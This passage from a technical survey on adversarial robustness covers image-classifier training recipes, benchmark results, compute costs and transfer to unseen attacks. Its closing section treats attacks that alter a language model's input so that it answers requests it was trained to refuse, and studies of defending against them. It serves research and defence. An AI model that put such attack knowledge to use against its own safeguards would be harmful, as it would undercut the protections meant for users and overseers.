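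This shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. The rule requires the distance to every possible image of a class, not only to the 5,000 in the training set. If only training images are used, a new photograph of a cat is no longer at distance 0 from the cats, and its nearest neighbour in colour values may well be a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements cover a finite sample and don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all images. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues raises a further doubt, because some photographs altered by at most 8/255 no longer showed their labelled class. An image of a dog could therefore exist within that distance of a given horse, even if CIFAR-10 contains none.

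Yang and colleagues attributed the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to current training methods. The robust networks they tested did far better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES and to Carmon and colleagues' method narrowed that gap and raised both clean and robust test accuracy.

Raghunathan and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2020 from linear regression. They showed that adding altered examples with correct labels can increase the error on unaltered ones, even when a single predictor fits all of them perfectly. This happens because there is too little data, and adding unlabelled examples can fix it. Of these explanations, this one fits the CIFAR-10 results best, because it explains why extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy, and why they improved clean accuracy far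 more in robust networks than in ordinary ones. Those results can't establish whether unlimited data would eliminate the loss of clean accuracy.

Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual definition of robustness creates part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. It requires the same prediction everywhere within the attack limit, even where the right answer changes, as with the altered horse that people take for a dog. They proposed requiring the prediction to match the true class probabilities for each altered image instead. Under this definition, a model that predicted those probabilities exactly would be both accurate and robust.

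Their scores on RobustBench show only a modest practical benefit. The comparison below is with Rebuffi and colleagues, who used the same networks and also added 1 million synthetic images.

| Network | Rebuffi and colleagues, clean / robust | Pang and colleagues, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 87.33% / 60.73% | 88.61% / 61.04% |
| WRN-70-16 | 88.54% / 64.20% | 89.01% / 63.35% |

The smaller network improved in both clean and robust accuracy, while the larger one gained half a point of clean accuracy and lost almost a point of robust accuracy. The recipes also differ in other settings. The leaderboard still uses the usual definition, so it may not measure some of what the new one is meant to achieve. But better images later raised clean accuracy by several times as much without changing the definition.

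### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Another way to recover clean accuracy is to run an ordinary classifier beside a robust one and average their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{acc}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}$$

Suppose the robust classifier's weight α is 0.8 and an attack makes the ordinary classifier assign probability 1 to a wrong class. The mixture is still right if the robust classifier puts the correct class ahead of that wrong one by more than 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. If the ordinary classifier instead assigns probability 1 to the correct class on a clean image, the mixture is right even when the robust classifier favors a wrong class, as long as that class leads the correct one by less than 25 points. Mixing therefore works when the robust classifier is confident in its correct answers, even under attack, and unsure of its wrong ones.

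*MixedNUTS* (2024) strengthens this pattern by passing raw scores through a nonlinear function before mixing. A grid search sets the function's three constants, and neither classifier needs further training. The function hardly changes each classifier's own accuracy, so the benefit comes from the change in their confidence. An earlier method, adaptive smoothing, trains an additional network to set the mixing weight for each image.

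| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Parameters | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 267 million | 77 billion |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 567 million | 117 billion |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 500 million | 151 billion |

The operation count in the first row comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' compute formula. Both mixtures combine a ResNet-152 with a WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images. The leaderboard has two WRN-70-16 networks trained this way, with robust accuracies of 70.69% and 71.07% and nearly equal clean accuracy. Compared with them, MixedNUTS gains about 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 or 1.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on which network is the fairer baseline. It also needs about twice as much computation as the WRN-70-16 alone to classify an image.

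Training choices can now achieve the same gain without a second network. Lowering β from 5 to 2 raised the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 by 1.8 points, with no loss of robust accuracy. Their ViT-L/2, with 302 million parameters, has higher clean and robust accuracy than MixedNUTS. Mixing is still useful to someone who already has a robust network and lacks the resources to retrain it.

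### Uneven costs across classes

A small drop in average accuracy can come from large losses in a few classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its 10 classes, so a two-point drop in clean accuracy could mean 20 more errors in every class or 200 more in the cat class alone.

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, describes two studies of how performance differs between classes or groups of data. Benz and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness differ between classes, particularly in adversarially trained models. They tried giving the classes different weights in the loss, but this reduced overall performance. Xu and colleagues proposed that adversarial training tends to create severe disparities between groups of data, and showed that it can.

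Both studies predate the large synthetic datasets. RobustBench lists only averages, so it doesn't show whether the newer recipes also improved accuracy on the weakest classes. Many of the trained models are public, so researchers could measure per-class accuracy without any new training.

### What a training step costs

Adversarial training takes more compute than standard training because it has to attack every image before learning from it. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the compute in one TRADES training step with ten attack steps, using a forward pass (one run of the network from image to prediction) as the unit. A backward pass takes about two units when it computes gradients that include the parameters and about one when it computes them only for the pixels.

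| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Predicting the clean image, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels | 20 |
| Predicting the clean and attacked images for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the parameters for both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Each step of ordinary training takes one forward and one full backward pass, or 3 units of compute, and adversarial training takes about nine times as much. Plain adversarial training, whose loss needs only the attacked image, takes 23 units, a little under eight times as much as ordinary training.

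Reducing the attack from ten steps to four would cut computation from 23 units to 11, but it lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues. Increasing it to sixteen steps would raise computation to 35 units, and robust accuracy rose by only half a point. Ten steps is a reasonable compromise, which may be why most teams use it.

Compute per step has changed little since 2020, but the number of steps and the size of the networks have grown greatly. The estimates below use Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, adjusted for plain training in the first row. The last row assumes that the transformer's compute per step is proportional to its training time.

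| Model | Images seen in training | Training operations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, baseline WRN-28-10 | 10 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 50.80% |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 500 million | about 2 × 10²¹ | 74.97% |

Computation grew about 600-fold from the first row to the third, while robust accuracy rose 23 points. The baseline took about an hour and a half on 32 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At the speed that Wu and colleagues report, their ViT-L/2 needed about 43 hours on a much larger and newer TPU system. They list the computation required as a limitation that may prevent others from reproducing their results.

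These figures exclude the computation used for generating synthetic images and for all the trial runs. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²² operations across 238 training runs, at least seven times what their best model needed. Once trained, however, an adversarially trained network takes exactly as much computation to classify an image as an ordinary network of the same design.

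## Tests on other datasets, other attacks and language models

Recipes developed on CIFAR-10 also work well for training new models on other image datasets or against a different limit on the attacker. The trained models are much less dependable against attacks that their training didn't include, and some changes that raise the headline score make a model weaker against other attacks. There is less evidence for language models, and their robustness is harder to measure.

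### The same recipes, retrained

Gowal and colleagues tested whether their 2020 recipe generalizes by training new models on other tasks with the same settings. One task was CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has only 500. With the attack limit still at 8/255, the recipe reached 36.88% robust accuracy with extra photographs, up from the previous record of 28.42%, and 30.03% without them, up from 18.95%.

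The tests also covered ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, which limit the straight-line length of the whole change to 128/255, or about 0.5, so the attacker can change a few pixel values a lot or many a little. Models trained against these attacks reached 80.53% accuracy under attack with extra photographs and 74.50% without, compared with earlier records of 72.91% and 69.24%.

These margins overstate the recipe's benefit, because the earlier records came from smaller networks. A fairer comparison for CIFAR-100 is with the WRN-34-10 trained with adversarial weight perturbation, also from 2020, which RobustBench lists at 28.86% robust accuracy. Without extra photographs, the WRN-70-16 of Gowal and colleagues is 1.2 points better than that model on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 points better than its counterpart on CIFAR-10.

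The house-number dataset SVHN provides a cleaner test because the team trained the same network, a WRN-28-10, with and without the full recipe. It scored 50.08% with plain adversarial training and early stopping, and 56.83% with the full recipe. This 6.75-point gain is larger than the 3.91-point gain on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-20. The team didn't test the changes separately on SVHN, so it is unknown which ones were responsible.

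Later recipes also keep their order from one benchmark to the next. Every model in this table is a WRN-70-16 trained for the attack in its column:

| Recipe | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, no added images | 57.14% | 74.50% | 30.03% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 1 million synthetic images | 64.20% | 80.42% | 34.64% |
| Gowal and colleagues, extra photographs | 65.87% | 80.53% | 36.88% |
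| Wang and colleagues, better generator | 70.69% | 84.97% | 42.66% |

Wang and colleagues' recipe still holds the CIFAR-100 record. The three columns aren't fully independent evidence, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photograph. But their agreement makes it unlikely that the large gains on CIFAR-10 came mainly from tuning to its test set.

The leaderboards also give a rough idea of whether gains from network size and better training images add up elsewhere. The next table shows how much higher robust accuracy is with Wang and colleagues' recipe than with Rebuffi and colleagues', on a small network and a large one.

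| Benchmark | Gain on WRN-28-10 | Gain on WRN-70-16 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | +6.58 | +6.49 | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | +4.88 | +4.55 | −0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | +6.71 | +8.02 | +1.31 |

On CIFAR-10 the gains are additive under both kinds of attack. On CIFAR-100 the larger network benefits more from the newer recipe than the smaller one does, and the difference is nearly three times the noise expected from four single runs. Perhaps a small network runs out of capacity sooner when it has 100 classes to tell apart. The recipes also differ in training length, so this is only suggestive.

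A robustness gain that is false on CIFAR-10 can also be false on CIFAR-100. MeanSparse, which replaces values near a channel's mean, raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the accuracy to 42.25%, just below the original network's.

### Architecture and training on ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test of whether these findings generalise. It has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and models usually see them at 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 49 times as many input values as in CIFAR-10. The usual attack limit is 4/255. In the list of models that Croce and colleagues maintained in May 2026, the best robust accuracy was 59.68%, with 78.62% clean accuracy. That model is a Swin-L, a large transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. A ResNet-50 from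 2019 has 29.22%. (The billion-parameter model with a reported 71.0% isn't on the list.)

The runner-up, another Swin-L, scores 59.56%. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on only 5,000 images, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the top two are effectively tied.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, measured the effect of several changes on small networks. On ImageNet, the stem, or first stage of a network, normally splits the image into separate patches, which are 16 × 16 pixels in vision transformers and 4 × 4 in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Singh and colleagues replaced the stem with a few overlapping convolutions that shrink the image gradually. They also started adversarial training from an ordinary trained model instead of random parameters, added heavy augmentation, and trained for longer. Each row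 below keeps the changes in the rows above it and gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patches | ConvNeXt-T, convolutions | ViT-S, patches | ViT-S, convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary model | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

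The first two rows show whether the gains from the new stem and the better starting point add up. On ConvNeXt-T, the changes gain 0.5 and 4.5 points separately and 5.1 together. On ViT-S (a small vision transformer), they gain 2.6 and 7.3 points separately and 12.5 together, which is 2.6 more than the sum of the separate gains.

Some of that surplus may come from extra training. Ordinary models with the new stem didn't exist, so the team fitted new stems to existing models and trained them for another 100 epochs without attacks. The models with patch stems didn't get those epochs.

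Heavy augmentation depends even more on the starting point. When Singh and colleagues used it on a ConvNeXt with random initial parameters, training failed, but when they started from an ordinarily trained model, the augmentation added about five points. Testing heavy augmentation alone would have led researchers to reject one of the most useful changes in the recipe, just as testing single changes on CIFAR-10 would have led them to reject CutMix.

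On ViT-S, heavy augmentation added almost nothing within 50 epochs, but extending training to 300 epochs then added four to five points. Transformers may need the longer training to benefit from augmentation. A 300-epoch run with light augmentation would settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

Some findings from CIFAR-10 didn't hold in these experiments. Weight averaging, which gained more than a point on CIFAR-10, had little or no effect, and neither weight decay nor label smoothing mattered when the team varied them around their default values. Models can still overfit on large datasets, as Rice and colleagues showed when they found severe robust overfitting on ImageNet, but heavy augmentation may already have dealt with the overfitting that these methods help to prevent.

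### Synthetic images and alignment on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues trained two larger ImageNet networks with synthetic images, with representation alignment (training the classifier to represent images as a diffusion model does), with both, and with neither. Both networks started from DINOv3, a model pretrained on images without labels. The team generated 4 million synthetic images and trained each network three times per combination, for 100 epochs each time.

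| Training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.40% | 51.62% |
| Alignment only | 51.77% | 52.95% |
| Synthetic images only | 54.34% | 54.88% |
| Both | 56.42% | 55.53% |
| Interaction | −0.29 | −0.68 |

On ConvNeXt-B, alignment adds 2.37 points without synthetic images and 2.08 with them. This difference is about the size of the noise, so the results are consistent with the gains from alignment and synthetic images adding together. But on CIFAR-10, the gain from alignment fell from 2.44 to 0.74 points when training included a million synthetic images.

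The ViT-B/16 results fit that picture less well. Alignment's gain falls from 1.33 to 0.65 points, and the interaction is about four times its standard error, so the overlap is real on this network, though smaller than on CIFAR-10.

The overlap may be smaller because the synthetic set is smaller relative to the real training set. Four million images is about three times the size of ImageNet's training set, while a million images is 20 times the size of CIFAR-10's. If alignment and synthetic images transfer some of the same knowledge from the diffusion model, a relatively small synthetic set may leave more for alignment to add. Training on 20 million or more ImageNet-like images would test this.

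The gains from alignment and pretraining also partly overlap. Alignment raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch from 48.06% to 50.24%, a gain of 2.18 points, compared with 0.65 for a ViT-B/16 that started from DINOv3. Pretraining adds 6.8 points without alignment and 5.3 with it. On CIFAR-100, with a million synthetic training images and no pretraining, alignment added 0.55 points for a WRN-28-10 and 0.91 for a ViT-B/2.

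### Attacks that training did not include

All the results so far are for models tested on the kind of attack they were trained to resist. Real attackers don't have to stay within the ℓ∞ limit, so Huang and colleagues also measured how CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks perform under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5.

| Model trained for ℓ∞ | Synthetic images | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ2 attack |
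|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| Redesigned WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 71.07% | 68.71% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| ViT-B/2 with alignment | 50 million | 72.03% | 73.68% |

Up to the third row, gains against ℓ∞ attacks carry over fairly well to ℓ2 attacks, with robust accuracy rising by 12 points under ℓ∞ and 8 under ℓ2. The gains in the next two rows do not carry over. The WRN-70-16 is 3.4 points better than the WRN-28-10 under ℓ∞ attacks but no better under ℓ2 attacks, and the version redesigned by Peng and colleagues has the higher ℓ∞ score of the two large networks but the lower ℓ2 score.

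The larger network resists ℓ2 attacks slightly better than the smaller one when both are trained for them. Wang and colleagues trained both this way, and the WRN-70-16 scored 84.97% and the WRN-28-10 83.68%. Training for a different attack therefore lowers the score by about 15 points on the larger network and 13 on the smaller one.

ℓ∞ training doesn't cover ℓ2 attacks because an ℓ2 attacker can change some values by more than the 8/255 allowed in training. A change of ℓ2 length 0.5 spread evenly over k values changes each by 0.5/√k. This exceeds 8/255 when k is below about 250, which is less than a tenth of an image's 3,072 values.

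Small improvements can also differ in how well they carry over to other attacks. On the WRN-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images, the decoupled KL loss raises accuracy by 0.44 points under ℓ∞ attacks but lowers it by 0.64 under ℓ2 attacks. Alignment raises it by 0.55 points under ℓ∞ attacks and 1.52 under ℓ2 attacks. The two methods are almost level in ℓ∞ accuracy, but alignment is about two points better under ℓ2 attacks.

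Singh and colleagues found much larger differences on ImageNet. They trained only for ℓ∞ attacks and tested under an ℓ2 limit of 2 as well. The table shows ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under that unseen attack, with the training changes added in the same order as before:

| Training | Patches | Convolutions | Gain from the new stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 epochs | 28.9% | 40.2% | +11.3 |
| Start from an ordinary model | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0.0 |
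| Heavy augmentation | 38.1% | 47.8% | +9.7 |
| 300 epochs | 38.0% | 48.4% | +10.4 |

The new stem never raised this network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by more than one point. Its main benefit appears only under attacks not used in training. Heavy augmentation raised the patch version's ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 points, a loss that a team would have missed if it had looked only at the standard benchmark.

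Whether gains add up can depend on the attack. For the same four ConvNeXt-T models, the gains from changing the stem and the starting point add up almost exactly under ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks, the two changes gain 11.3 and 13.5 points separately but only 13.5 together.

In the ViT-B/16 models of Huang and colleagues, the interaction between alignment and synthetic images changes sign with the attack. Their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects under ℓ∞ attacks, which were used in training, but larger under ℓ2 attacks, which were not. Synthetic images alone raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.26 points and lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 2.51. With alignment added, ℓ2 accuracy was 2.55 points above that of the network with neither, although the separate effects predict a small loss. The ℓ2 scores varied by about a point between runs, but the interaction of 2.9 points is more than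 three times its standard error.

### Fog, masks and other visible changes

Adversarial training can also affect a model's accuracy on images altered by noise, blur, bad weather and other changes that aren't designed to fool it. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with many such corruptions, an ordinary WRN-28-10 has an accuracy of 73.46%. A WRN-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks with extra photographs reaches 82.82%, and one trained against ℓ2 attacks reaches 88.23%. The larger network and extra data probably account for some of the improvement.

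The results behind these averages vary widely between corruptions. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, adversarial training can also lower the average. A wide ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks scores 36.09% on corrupted images, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

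Zimmerli and colleagues tested a wider range of visible changes in their scaling study of 36 vision models. They shifted colours and brightness, laid geometric masks over images, and pasted in other objects. They also tested corrupted photographs and artistic versions of the classes. They counted an attack as successful if a model misclassified an image it had classified correctly before. None of the attacks used a model's gradients, and the changes had no size limit.

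The study's average benefit of 3.2 points from ten times as much data is misleading because the larger models had usually trained on more data too (the correlation between model size and data was 0.59). When the team fitted both factors together, the benefit of the extra data fell to 0.46 points, while making models ten times larger still lowered the attack success rate by 12.5 points. Attacks fooled the most robust model, DINOv2-G, 10.3% of the time. It had trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on 22 billion.

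The joint fit has no interaction term for data and size, so it assumes their effects are additive. It also provides little information about robustness to AutoAttack, under which ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy.

The team then trained three ResNet-50s on masked images. These networks were robust to masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to masks of new colours. As with ℓ2 attacks, training against one type of change gave limited protection against other types.

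### Clean accuracy on harder datasets

Robust models are less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images, and the gap varies by benchmark. *VanillaBench* compares the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average gap is 3.5 points on the CIFAR-10 benchmark for ℓ2 attacks, 7.6 on the CIFAR-10 benchmark for ℓ∞ attacks, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

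The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain, because 28 of its 38 comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one. The ten exact matches average 14.0 points. On ImageNet every match is exact, but the ordinary models use older training recipes, and newer ones would make them more accurate and widen the gap. All these averages also include early robust models, which lost more accuracy than recent ones.

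Mixing a robust classifier with an ordinary one recovers more clean accuracy when the robust classifier has lost more of it. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. It gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gains only about two points of clean accuracy for a similar loss of robust accuracy.

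### Language models

Attacks on a language model alter the text it receives, for instance to make it answer a request it was trained to refuse. Developers can train the model on such inputs, much as they do with images.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at the research organisation FAR AI studied how this depends on model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Their first results, from 2024, showed little or no benefit from size alone, but larger models gained more from adversarial training. Image classifiers show the same interaction. Increasing a network's size adds several points of accuracy against AutoAttack if the network is adversarially trained, but does little otherwise.

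In the 2025 version of the study, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each example takes more computation to process.

The study also compared what attackers and defenders gain from additional computation. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, attackers currently gain more when the model's size is fixed, but defence scales better in larger models. If this trend continues and attackers don't find more efficient methods, the advantage might eventually shift to defenders.

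These experiments mainly used classification tasks, such as detecting spam, in which each input has a correct answer. This makes robustness measurable, but it leaves out much of what people worry about in a general-purpose assistant. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the problems in language model research are less clearly defined than small changes to images, harder to solve, and harder to evaluate. Progress was slow even on the image problem, and they warn that another decade of work could bring no meaningful progress.

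The contrast with CIFAR-10 supports much of their argument. In CIFAR-10 tests, a single number defines the permitted changes, every image has one label, and a program can check whether an attack succeeded. For a chatbot, there is no agreed limit on permitted inputs, and whether a reply is harmful can be a matter of judgement. Automatic attacks are also weaker on text, because an attacker can't change a word slightly in the direction of a gradient, as they can with a pixel. A failed attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence that the model is robust.

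This makes it much harder to test whether the gains from several defences add up. Measuring the interaction between two defences means combining scores from four models. An attack that happens to suit one model, or a judge that scores one model's refusals more strictly, could shift the result by more than the defences do. On CIFAR-10, researchers needed AutoAttack and years of corrected claims before they could trust differences of one or two points. Progress on narrower problems is still possible, and the FAR AI experiments found consistent trends by fixing the task and the attacks in advance.
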